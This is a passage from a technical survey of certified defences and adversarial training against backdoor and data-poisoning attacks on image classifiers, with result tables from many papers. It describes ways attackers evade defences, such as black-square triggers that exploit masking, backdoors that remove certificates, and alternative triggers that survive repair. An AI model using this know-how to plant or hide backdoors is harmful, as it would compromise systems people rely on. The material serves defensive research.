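- The defence can't fall through to a wrong majority. If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch disagrees with it, and since every second mask then also gives $y$, the defence returns $y$ at the second step.

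The condition on the 666 combinations is sufficient but not necessary, and with an unsuitable network it fails almost everywhere. On German traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues found that a single mask over the centre raised one network's error to between 50% and 59%, because it hid the digits or the symbol. That network got no certificate for any of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test. They then trained networks on images with random pairs of masks already applied. For their larger network and a patch covering 2.4% of the image, the results were:

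| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 4.8% | 0.254 to 0.952 |
| With masks | 85.7% | 60.0% | 0.143 to 0.400 |

The first bracket is so wide that it is nearly useless. In the second, 286 of the 2,000 test images failed under attack, 1,200 had certificates and 514 remain undecided. Many of the 514 may well be vulnerable, because Saxena and colleagues designed their patches to fool the bare network, ignoring the masking, and tried only one random position per image.

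### Certified accuracy from 2020 to 2026

Chiang and colleagues' best network for 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10, which cover 2.4% of the image, had a certified accuracy of 30.3%. They expected their method not to scale to ImageNet. In the same year, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed voting over image regions. The classifier sees one narrow band of the image at a time, and each band gets a vote. A patch of width $m$ touches at most $m+s-1$ bands of width $s$ (*Filtered-ViT*, 2025). On a 32-pixel image with one band starting at each column, a 5-pixel patch can touch 8 of the 32 bands of width 4. Moving a vote from the leading class to a rival narrows the gap by two, so the patch cannot overturn a lead of more than 16 votes. However, a classifier that sees only narrow bands makes more mistakes on clean images.

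PatchCleanser avoids that problem because each mask hides only part of the image, and its certified accuracy was much higher. The table gives certified accuracy for square patches anywhere in the image. The voting figures and PatchCleanser's CIFAR-10 figure come from a comparison in *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), and the last three rows come from tests in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

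| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 2% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds (2020) | 30.3% (2.4% patch) | – |
| Voting over regions (2020) | 56.2% (2.4% patch) | 14.0% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | 89.1% (2.4% patch) | 62.1% |
| PatchCURE, tested in 2026 | 80.9% (2% patch) | 53.4% |
| VOT, a newer voting method, tested in 2026 | 68.6% (2% patch) | 41.2% |
| MRCert (2026) | 67.4% (2% patch) | 39.5% |

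*PatchCURE* (2023) is related to PatchCleanser but runs faster. Smaller patches are easier to certify against. With a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of an ImageNet image, PatchCURE reached 63.5%.

Lyu and colleagues claim much higher figures for CertMask, 75.5% on ImageNet and 96.4% on CIFAR-10, with the same patch sizes as for PatchCleanser. CertMask uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly $k$ of them cover any patch, with $k=6$ in the main experiments. If the predictions disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly $k$ times, or the majority label if there is none. They prove that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote returns the correct label. Suppose the six masks that cover the patch and a seventh that covers part of it give the correct label, and all the rest give the attacker's label. No label appears exactly six times, so the defence returns the majority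 label, which is the attacker's. Until someone proves that the attacker can't arrange this, 75.5% isn't a safe basis for an upper bound on robust loss.

The best fully proven ImageNet figure therefore seems to be an older one, from *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which kept PatchCleanser's procedure and improved the training. Lyu and colleagues give its certified accuracy as 64.9% for a 2% patch, so robust loss is at most 0.351.

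Certified detection guarantees a warning when a patch changes the prediction, but it doesn't recover the right label. Its scores are higher because this guarantee is weaker. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certificates for almost all correctly classified images on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, with patches covering 2% to 2.4% of the image. These figures bound robust loss only if a warning doesn't count as an error.

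### Certificates for a poisoned model

PatchCleanser's theorem assumes a fixed classifier, a clean image with a correct label, masks that cover every patch position, and correct predictions under every pair of masks. It makes no assumption about the training data, so the certificate holds even if someone poisoned the classifier, and it covers any trigger that fits inside the permitted square. One minus the certified accuracy on clean non-target images is therefore an upper bound on the backdoor success rate for such triggers.

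That ceiling applies to the classifier with the masking defence around it. Without the defence, the network may still send every triggered input to the attacker's label. The ceiling also does not apply to a trigger spread over the whole image. An attacker who knows about the defence could use a black square as the trigger, since PatchCleanser's masks are black squares. The masks might then set off the backdoor, and certified accuracy would collapse, making the defence useless even though the theorem would still hold.

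High certified accuracy on clean images doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) describes MNIST networks with a backdoor that targets the certificates. On ordinary images, their accuracy and certified robustness nearly matched those of clean networks. On triggered images, certified robustness fell by up to 95 percentage points. One version still classified the triggered images correctly, so the trigger removed only the certificates.

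Certificates also give little information about a single suspicious input. Zhou and colleagues prove that if a masking defence such as PatchCleanser certifies a clean image, it can't certify any patched version that fools the undefended network. This is because a mask that hides the patch changes the prediction back, while the certificate requires the prediction to stay the same under every mask. Their method, MRCert, applies up to four masks to avoid this limitation. Among ImageNet images that a real attack had altered with 16-pixel patches and that fooled the network, MRCert certified 35.1% and PatchCURE certified none.

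This may explain why PatchCleanser certified close to 0% of images with triggers in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. The paper's explanation is that the triggers were too large for the masks to cover. But if the certification ran on images that already carried the triggers, as the description suggests, we should expect a figure near zero even for small triggers.

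A guarantee against poisoning has to cover training. *RAB* (2020) changes the training process so that, with high probability, a model trained on poisoned data gives the same prediction on a test input as one trained on the clean data. This guarantee holds only if the size of the backdoor pattern is within a certified radius, and the prediction may still be wrong because the model trained on clean data may be wrong too. *FullCert* (2024) also certifies training and inference together.

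## Both measures on the same networks: adversarial training against backdoors

Adversarial training also acts during training, but for real networks it gives no guarantee against poisoning. Manoj and Blum prove that under idealised conditions it either removes a backdoor or exposes the poisoned data. They also measured both backdoor success rate and robust loss on MNIST networks trained this way. A year earlier, Weng, Lee and Wu had reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020) that adversarial training made their backdoors much more successful. The two results are compatible because the poisoned images differed. Manoj and Blum's had wrong labels and a faint trigger that PGD could reproduce, while Weng and colleagues' had correct labels and stickers that PGD mostly could not reproduce.

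### A test for poisoned training data

Manoj and Blum's Theorem 14 concerns a short procedure for a learner who suspects the training set $S$:

1. Find the classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ with the lowest robust loss on $S$, including any poisoned examples.
2. If that loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small target for robust loss, accept the classifier.
3. Otherwise, reject the training set as corrupted.

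According to the theorem, the learner defeats the attacker with probability at least $1-\delta$, either by getting a classifier that resists the backdoor or by rejecting the data. The number of examples required is of the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC}(\mathcal{L}) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ contains, for each classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, a record of which labelled examples some patch can make it misclassify. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set of examples on which every possible pattern of right and wrong occurs among these records.

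The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- There are two classes, each with between 1/50 and 49/50 of the data, and the true labeler is in $\mathcal{H}$.
- The learner knows the patch class, the trigger belongs to it, and its patches don't change true labels.
- The learner can compute robust loss on $S$ and find the classifier that minimises it.
- $\text{VC}(\mathcal{L})$ is finite, and there is enough clean data.

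The third assumption is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows an efficient way to minimise robust loss exactly for neural networks. Getting enough data can also be a problem. For linear classifiers on $d$ features and suitable sets of small changes, $\text{VC}(\mathcal{L})$ is at most $d+1$, or 785 for MNIST pixels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, but if the formula's hidden constant is 1, reaching $\varepsilon = 0.1$ takes about 79,000 examples and reaching $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes nearly 8 million.

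The proof has two cases. If the training set is mostly clean, some classifier has a low robust loss on it, and with enough data its loss is also low on new inputs. If the set contains many poisoned examples, a classifier that fits them has a high success rate and therefore a high non-target robust loss, which contradicts a low loss on the clean examples. The second case assumes that the classifier fits all the poisoned examples, but a classifier can have a low average loss and still get a few of them wrong.

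A direct calculation avoids this gap. Let $b$ be the classifier's backdoor success rate, $\alpha$ the poisoning fraction and $\pi$ the target class's share of the clean data. Apart from sampling error, the robust loss on the training set satisfies

$$\text{RL}_S \;\geq\; \alpha(1-b) + (1-\alpha)(1-\pi)\,b.$$

The first term counts poisoned examples that the classifier doesn't label $t$. Each is an error, because its label in the data is $t$. The second counts clean non-target examples that the adversary could turn into errors by adding the trigger. Whatever the value of $b$, the sum is at least the smaller of $\alpha$ and $(1-\alpha)(1-\pi)$, so heavy poisoning must show up in the loss. Dropping the first term gives a ceiling on the success rate:

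$$b \leq \frac{\text{RL}_S}{(1-\alpha)(1-\pi)}.$$

With two balanced classes and 2% poisoning, a classifier accepted at a robust loss of 0.04 has a success rate of at most about 0.08.

The calculation also shows why minimising robust loss removes the backdoor. Ignoring the poisoned examples adds about $\alpha$ to the robust loss, while learning the trigger adds at least $(1-\alpha)(1-\pi)$. Ignoring them gives a lower loss as long as clean non-target examples comfortably outnumber poisoned ones.

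### After a rejection

A rejection doesn't identify the poisoned examples, or even show that an attacker was involved. If 5% of the labels were wrong through carelessness, a classifier that gave the right answers would also have a training loss of at least 0.05. The theorem rules this out by assuming that all the clean labels are correct.

Manoj and Blum go on to prove that filtering out the poison and learning a robust classifier despite it are nearly equivalent problems. If a learner can delete enough poisoned examples while keeping nearly all the clean ones, minimising robust loss on what remains gives a robust classifier. In the other direction, a learner who already has a training method that tolerates poison can build a filter:

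1. Split the training set at random into two halves.
2. Train a robust classifier on each half.
3. Run each classifier on the other half and mark every example whose label it disagrees with.
4. Delete the marked examples.

A robust classifier classifies a stamped spam email as "spam" even if it is labelled "not spam", so the filter marks the email. The proof holds for poisoning fractions up to 1/6 and requires the method in step 2 to tolerate twice the actual fraction. Manoj and Blum leave open which problems have efficient algorithms for both filtering and adversarial training.

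### The MNIST experiment

Manoj and Blum tried the procedure on a small neural network with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. They trained it for two epochs (passes through the data) without tuning the settings. The trigger was the faint "X", and PGD could change each pixel by up to 0.3. They poisoned 0%, 5%, 15%, 20% or 30% of the training set and repeated the experiment with each of the ten digits as the target. They list one random seed for each of the two software libraries they used.

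These are the results for target label 0:

| Poisoning fraction | Ordinary training: success rate | Ordinary training: test robust loss | Adversarial training: success rate | Adversarial training: test robust loss | Adversarial training: training robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
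| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.41 |

With ordinary training, the backdoor works on practically every image once the data contains any poison. With adversarial training, it almost never works until the poisoning fraction reaches 0.30, and even then only on about one image in twenty. Clean test error rises slightly at first, from 0.02 without poison to 0.03 at fractions from 0.05 to 0.20, and then to 0.06 at 0.30.

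The results hardly depend on the target digit. Across all ten, the adversarially trained networks had these ranges:

| Poisoning fraction | Success rate | Test robust loss | Training robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.08–0.09 | 0.07–0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.12–0.14 |
| 0.15 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.23–0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.27–0.32 |
| 0.30 | 0.03–0.06 | 0.13–0.20 | 0.38–0.43 |

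These ten runs make a fluke less likely, but they don't show how much the results would change with new seeds. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reprints the table for target 0 with the same figures, so it isn't a replication.

The training robust loss rises with the poisoning fraction because the networks mostly do not learn the poisoned labels. At a fraction of 0.30 with target 0, errors on about 95% of the poisoned images would contribute 0.285 to the plain training error, and errors on 6% of the clean images would add 0.042. The total of 0.327 matches the reported training error of 0.33. The same calculation reproduces the other poisoned columns. Plain training error after adversarial training is therefore nearly as good a warning as robust loss, and it takes much less computation. After ordinary training it gives no warning, because the network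 learns the poisoned labels too and its training error stays at 0.01.

The fit is also consistent with the earlier argument. At a poisoning fraction of 0.05, clean non-target images outnumber poisoned ones by about 17 to 1. At 0.30 the ratio is only about 2 to 1, and the backdoor begins to work despite adversarial training.

Manoj and Blum don't set a rejection threshold. On unpoisoned data, their adversarially trained network has a robust loss of about 0.08, so a learner might take that as $\varepsilon$ and reject anything above 0.16. This rule would accept all ten networks at a poisoning fraction of 0.05, whose success rates are at most 0.01. It would reject every network at the higher fractions, including twenty at 0.15 and 0.20 with success rates of at most 0.02. Rejection here is a sign of bad data but a poor guide to whether the backdoor works.

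The rule also depends on knowing what robust loss to expect from clean data. Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because a network can reach a low robust loss on it. Adversarially trained networks do much worse on harder datasets. Weng and colleagues' networks classified only 48.9% of CIFAR-10 images and 18.4% of ImageNet images correctly under PGD. A few points of extra loss from poisoning would be difficult to notice when the loss is already that high.

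### The gap on the clean network

The largest gap between the two measures is in the first row of the table for target 0, where the ordinary network has no backdoor. Once the data are poisoned, both measures are 1.00 under ordinary training.

Almost all of the gap on the clean network comes from ordinary adversarial examples, because PGD searched far beyond the stated patch class, which contains only the "X". The ten tables allow an estimate of robust loss for the stated class. With ordinary training and no poison, the success rate rounds to 0.00 for every target digit, so each rate is below 0.005. Adding up the wrong labels over all ten digits shows that the "X" can cause errors on at most 4.5% of images, and clean error adds at most 1.5%. If the ten unpoisoned networks behave alike, robust loss with only the "X" available would be at most about 0.06.

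The results for the poisoned networks support the same conclusion. If an adversary could only add the "X", robust loss for an ordinary poisoned network would be about 0.90, because the trigger fools the network on the nine non-target digits but pushes pictures of a 0 towards their correct label. The reported loss is 1.00, so PGD also found changes that fool the network on nearly all the 0s.

The clean network has no backdoor and is not robust, but a tester might suspect a backdoor from its robust loss alone or think it robust from its success rate alone. Adversarial training makes the network resist small changes in general, which narrows the gap to between 0.09 and 0.14 for target 0.

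### Repairing a poisoned model

Wei and colleagues use adversarial training at a later stage. Their defender already has a poisoned model $h_0$ and a small set of clean data, and wants to turn it into a repaired model $h$ without knowing the trigger or the target label. They assume one trigger and one target label. Their Assumption 1 is that for every clean image $x$ the defender holds, the change made by the trigger belongs to a fixed set $\mathcal{S}$ of permitted changes:

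$$\text{patch}^*(x) - x \in \mathcal{S}.$$

Under this assumption, their Proposition 3 puts the tighter bound from the earlier discussion, written $R_{\text{sub}}$, between the success rate and non-target robust loss:

$$\text{BSR}(h) \;\leq\; R_{\text{sub}}(h) \;\leq\; \text{RL}_{\neq t}(h).$$

In symbols, $R_{\text{sub}}$ is the share of non-target images $x$ for which some permitted change produces an altered image $x'$ with

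$$\begin{cases} h(x') = h_0(x') \neq y & \text{if } h_0(\text{patch}^*(x)) = t,\\ h(x') \neq y & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Wei and colleagues call an altered image that gives both models the same wrong label a **shared adversarial example**.

$R_{\text{sub}}$ can be a much lower ceiling on the success rate than non-target robust loss. Suppose the original trigger works on 95 of 100 non-target images. Permitted changes can fool the repaired model on 60 of the 100, but they produce shared adversarial examples on only 12 of the 95 and fool the repaired model on 3 of the other 5. The ceiling then falls from 0.60 to (12 + 3)/100 = 0.15. If the original trigger works on none of the images, $R_{\text{sub}}$ equals non-target robust loss.

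Their defence, Shared Adversarial Unlearning, alternates between finding shared adversarial examples and training the repaired model to stop agreeing with the original model's wrong label on them. In the experiments it used 5% of the clean training data and a five-step PGD search with a limit of 0.2 per pixel. These are results on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data poisoned. LF and SIG are attacks that use low-frequency patterns and a wave-shaped pattern, and the last three columns refer to triggered non-target images after the repair:

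| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Correct label after | Other wrong label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% | 1.53% | 88.81% | 9.66% |
| Blended | 99.92% | 6.14% | 64.89% | 28.97% |
| Input-Aware | 98.26% | 1.27% | 88.54% | 10.19% |
| LF | 99.28% | 4.18% | 81.54% | 14.28% |
| SIG | 98.27% | 1.67% | 57.96% | 40.37% |

The repaired models classified between 88.6% and 91.6% of clean images correctly, so their errors on BadNets and Input-Aware images are roughly what we would expect without a trigger. The Blended and SIG triggers still cause many additional errors. This is consistent with the defence's aim, since an altered image counts as dealt with if the repaired model gives it a different wrong label from the one the original model gave. The method lowers the success rate directly but only partly improves robust loss.

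On Tiny ImageNet, the defence cut the success rate of BadNets from 100% to 0.53%. The earlier method based on universal perturbations left it at 98.31%, even though BadNets uses a single fixed pattern, which that method should handle best.

### When adversarial training raises the success rate

Weng and colleagues trained networks from scratch on poisoned data, as Manoj and Blum did, but used a clean-label attack. They put a small sticker in the bottom-right corner of some images from the target class and kept the correct labels. The sticker was 3 by 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21 by 21 on ImageNet. The success rates were:

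| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 48.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 18.4% |

They give the poisoning rate as 5% of the training examples, all from the target class. On ImageNet this presumably means 5% of the target class, because a single class out of 1,000 holds only about 0.1% of the images, too few to make up 5% of the whole training set. If they used the same convention on MNIST, the poisoning fraction there may be only about 0.005.

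In their supplement, Weng and colleagues changed PGD's limit and number of steps, measured the size of changes differently, doubled the number of filters in each layer, and replaced PGD with a one-step search. In every case, adversarial training gave a higher backdoor success rate than ordinary training. The size of the increase is less certain. On MNIST, the success rate was 67.2% with 10 search steps and 57.7% with 20, and without repeated runs we can't tell whether that difference is due to chance.

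On MNIST, the network resists PGD on 93.4% of images, but the sticker trigger succeeds on 67.2%. If PGD's patch class contained the triggered images, robust loss on non-target images would be at least 0.672. So either PGD missed many successful changes, or most of the triggered images lay outside its limit.

Another of their experiments favours the second explanation. They trained an MNIST network with interval bound propagation, using a limit of 0.4 per pixel. The network had certificates for 84.1% of test images and a backdoor success rate of 92.4%. The certificates cap robust loss at 0.159 and non-target robust loss at about 0.18, so the success rate could reach 92.4% only if at least three-quarters of the triggered non-target images were outside the certified class. Similarly, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) notes that if no change within some radius alters the model's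 prediction on an image, a trigger smaller than that radius can't work on that image.

A trigger outside the class explains how the backdoor can survive, but not why adversarial training makes it stronger. Weng and colleagues examined which pixels most influenced the networks' predictions and found that adversarially trained networks rely more on large, visible features. They argue that ordinary networks can recognise the target class from subtle patterns, which adversarial training makes unreliable because small changes easily destroy them. On this account, a sticker that always appears with the target label is a reliable substitute. This fits the earlier finding by Turner and colleagues that clean-label attacks work better when the poisoned images are distorted and hard to recognise, since adversarial training distorts every training image in a similar way.

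Another of Weng and colleagues' triggers fits this explanation less well. It sets the blue channel of a small region to zero, which they describe as a feature that isn't robust by human standards. Adversarial training still raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%. The likely common factor is that both triggers change some pixels by far more than PGD's limit of 8 out of 255, so PGD can't erase them.

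In Manoj and Blum's experiment, a triggered 7 labelled 0 conflicts with thousands of clean 7s that PGD can alter in the same way, and the model learns the clean label. In a clean-label attack, the triggered images already belong to the target class, so their labels create no conflict. The true labeler has a robust loss of 0 on that training set, so the test in Theorem 14 rejects nothing. A classifier with low robust loss would still resist a trigger within the patch class, but low robust loss does not ensure resistance to a sticker outside that class.

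The two experiments also start from different baselines. Manoj and Blum's attack already succeeds every time with ordinary training, so adversarial training couldn't have raised its success rate. Weng and colleagues deliberately chose a weak attack, which left plenty of room for an increase. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of their paper (2020) preferred a narrower claim than a general trade-off, and it describes the results of the experiments better. The claim is that robust models use different features from ordinary ones and are therefore more likely to pick up triggers that agree with an image's class.

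Weng and colleagues also found that adversarial training affects other defences. One defence looks for poisoned examples by their unusual internal activations. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with dirty-label poison, 81.6% of the examples it removed were poisoned, compared with 50.1% on adversarially trained networks with clean-label poison. Another defence, which reconstructs the trigger from a finished model and trains the model to ignore it, did better on adversarially trained networks. It reduced the success rate of a complex watermark to 1.2% on these networks, compared with 39.3% on ordinary ones. Both comparisons change the labels as well as the training method, so neither isolates the effect of adversarial training.

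### Matching the search to the trigger

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) found both effects on CIFAR-10. They reproduced the rise with a 3-by-3-pixel clean-label checkerboard trigger, whose success rate reached 100% before collapsing at the largest limit. They therefore call the findings of Weng and colleagues incomplete. But the loss of clean accuracy at that limit made adversarial training a poor way to stop this trigger.

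Spatial adversarial training, a different kind of search, worked much better. It moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, which distorts a small patch. It cut the success rate of the checkerboard trigger from 100% to 3.03%, with a clean accuracy of 84.21%. Training with random movements gave about the same clean accuracy but left the success rate at 44.98%, so searching for harmful movements made a real difference.

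Against a Hello Kitty picture blended over the whole image, adversarial training worked better with the usual search, which limits the change to each pixel. At a limit of 4/255, it cut the success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%. The picture would have to be blended at less than 2% to be sure of staying within that limit, so the trigger was almost certainly outside the patch class. Adversarial training can therefore defeat a trigger that the inequality between the two measures doesn't cover.

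Because a defender doesn't know the trigger in advance, Gao and colleagues combined the two searches. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the combination lowered the average success rate from 97.24% to 2.44%. Average clean accuracy fell from 94.41% to 81.60%, a large loss for a model that may never have been poisoned. The combination worked less well against one attack on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.88% of the time.

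### Later tests

By 2024, the idea that robust models may be more vulnerable to backdoors had become fairly common. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) attributes this general observation to five papers, including the one by Weng and colleagues. Newer experiments mostly show that adversarial training fails to remove a backdoor, which is a weaker finding than showing that it makes one stronger.

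*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested adversarial training against the Grond attack. On CIFAR-10, with three network architectures, the training greatly improved accuracy under PGD but did not reduce the backdoor success rate, even though Grond's trigger is itself a kind of adversarial perturbation. This result doesn't contradict the inequality. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks often still get about half of attacked images wrong, so a backdoor could be fairly successful even with a trigger inside the patch class, and a trigger larger than the training limit could succeed more often.

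Adversarial training is even less able to counter a backdoor that has no small trigger. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) describes models that assign images from an unrelated class to the attacker's label. The training methods included adversarial training with perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255. In the poisoned models, the success rate was close to the ordinary accuracy, as if the backdoor images were an ordinary part of the target class. No small change turns a normal test image into a backdoor image, so robust loss has no direct bearing on the success rate.

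Adversarial training doesn't reliably remove triggers that nobody planted, either. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, researchers searched five adversarially trained ImageNet networks for small patterns that send many images to one label. They consistently found patterns with success rates above 70% in networks trained with small limits. At the largest limit they mention, the pattern had to be so big that they no longer counted it as a valid backdoor. The success rate of a second kind of trigger, which alters the network's internal features, fell to 20% at a much smaller limit.

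## Other triggers that a test with one trigger misses

The backdoor success rate describes how a network responds to a single trigger. A network with a rate near zero for that trigger can still fail on another, whether that is a moved or strengthened version of the original or a different trigger altogether. An attacker may also aim for a low rate, as Riaz and Yu point out, so a low rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

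Some researchers look for one new patch that works on most images. Others fit a separate change to each image, which is easier. In both cases, a high success rate needs to be compared with the rate from the same search on a clean network.

### Single patches that match the planted trigger

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, asked whether someone who has a poisoned network but not its trigger can still control it. They trained networks to tell apart two or five ImageNet classes and planted a 30-by-30-pixel patch of random colours as the trigger. A person then looked through altered images that fool a smoothed version of the network and made new patches of the same size from suspicious regions.

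The three poisoning methods were BadNets, the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, and the hidden-trigger attack, which also keeps correct labels on the poisoned images. The last column of the table gives the rate for patches cut at random from the same altered images.

| Poisoning method | Classes | Planted trigger | Best alternative patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 20.39% |
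| BadNets | 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 11.02% |
| Hidden trigger | 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 14.93% |
| Hidden trigger | 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 14.32% |
| Clean label | 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 8.23% |
| Clean label | 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 18.02% |

An alternative patch beat the planted trigger on all six networks, but the comparison favours the alternatives. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021) explain that the alternative's figure for each network is the highest among the patches they show. For the five-class BadNets network they show four patches, with rates of 66.45%, 75.90%, 85.80% and 89.20%, and one of these did worse than the planted trigger. The tests were also small. Each two-class network was tested on 50 images, so the gaps there amount to only two to four images. The five-class networks had 200 images each, and the 16.6-point gap for BadNets is too large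 to be explained by sampling error alone. Together, the results suggest that the alternatives work about as well as the original trigger, and sometimes better.

The other triggers don't have to look like the planted one either. In another experiment, the planted trigger was black and white, like the pandas in the pictures, and succeeded 75.80% of the time. Two noisy patches that looked nothing like it succeeded 88.60% and 83.00% of the time.

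Sun and colleagues repeated the exercise on networks from TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, without knowing the exact triggers. They sampled 20 poisoned networks from each of four rounds with increasingly complex backdoors, and left out triggers that work like photo filters. The average success rate of their patches fell from 98.76% in the first round to 82.20% in the last.

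Nobody had tried to repair any of these networks, and the planted triggers in the ImageNet networks still worked. The results therefore show that one backdoor can respond to many patches, but not that the other patches keep working after a defence disables the planted one.

### The same search on clean networks

Brown and colleagues had already shown with stickers that a single patch can fool a network with no backdoor, so Sun and colleagues checked whether their own method also breaks clean networks. On a clean ImageNet network, two patches made with their method produced error rates of only 8.04% and 1.84%, even though the search used the larger of the main experiments' two limits on how much an image could be altered. These rates count every wrong label, including the network's ordinary mistakes, so the share of images sent to any one label is probably even lower.

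A user study gave a similar result and depended less on the researchers' own skill. Five people who knew some machine learning but nothing about backdoors used the method on TrojAI networks. Their patches succeeded 97% of the time on poisoned networks and 6% of the time on clean ones. The control was weaker for two other clean TrojAI networks. Sun and colleagues report only that these networks still classified more than half of the patched images correctly, so the error rate could have been nearly 50%.

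In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues searched clean networks more thoroughly and found much more. They downloaded 56 networks that nobody had poisoned, looked for triggers similar to those in published backdoor attacks, and found 315, with at least one in every network. One patch, covering 0.9% of the picture, made a clean VGG16 network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to the same label. At about 22 by 22 pixels, it is smaller than the patches that barely affected Sun and colleagues' clean network. In a clean text classifier, the single word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of about 90% of film reviews.

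The low error rates in Sun and colleagues' control therefore show that their method finds little in clean networks, but not that clean networks have few working triggers. A clean network normally scores close to zero on a trigger planted in a different network, yet each of the 56 had some other trigger that worked, so a low score on one trigger would normally have hidden a failure on another. Tao and colleagues attribute such triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data. Existing scanners, which look for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315.

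The best comparison of clean and poisoned networks is in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme. The evaluators tested networks that classify traffic signs in street scenes to find out whether natural weaknesses explain why detectors sometimes flag clean networks as poisoned. They optimised single patches in three sizes, either on the sign or in the background, and ran each attack five times per network.

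Success rates were "fairly similar between clean and poisoned models", though slightly lower on average for the poisoned ones. Patch size made a large difference. In a 256-by-256 image, a background patch of 48 by 48 pixels almost always worked well, while one of 16 by 16 pixels typically succeeded less than 20% of the time.

The one clear difference between clean and poisoned networks appeared with small and medium patches on the sign, where only the poisoned networks had a long tail of high success rates. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the small patches that scored above 80% on poisoned networks sent images to that trigger's label, compared with 18% when the class had none. Most of the patches in the first group were in effect rediscoveries of the planted backdoor, and many looked like the original trigger. Once the evaluators removed every patch that shared a source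 or target label with a planted trigger, the clean and poisoned networks looked alike.

This fits both earlier findings. Poisoning adds a weakness that leads to the attacker's label, and Sun and colleagues found that a search can exploit it with patches other than the planted one. For other labels, a poisoned network has much the same natural weaknesses as a clean one. Reese and colleagues consider those weaknesses less severe than planted triggers, which the programme designed to work almost every time, but still worrying. A natural trigger can occasionally be almost as reliable as a planted one, as Tao and colleagues' VGG16 patch shows.

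### Changes fitted to each image after a defence

In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues studied repaired networks, which none of the previous tests included. They planted four kinds of backdoor (BadNets, Blend, WaNet and Input-Aware) in two architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. For each image, they then searched for a small change that produces the attacker's label and also moves the network's internal features in the same direction as the planted trigger does. They call these changes alternative triggers.

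Before any defence, these changes succeeded on 63.44% to 100% of images when each pixel could change by up to 32/255 (about 0.125 on a scale from 0 to 1). They succeeded more often than the planted trigger in 19 of the 24 combinations of attack, dataset and architecture.

Abad and colleagues then applied three defences. BAN retrains the network while disturbing its neurons, and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) retrains it to focus on the same parts of an image as a clean network does. These are the results, all for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

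| Backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

The third defence, trigger-aware unlearning, assumes that the defender has recovered the planted trigger, and retrains the network on triggered images with their correct labels. Abad and colleagues report that this also brought the planted trigger's success rate close to chance, except for the Input-Aware attack, but that alternative triggers often remained highly effective.

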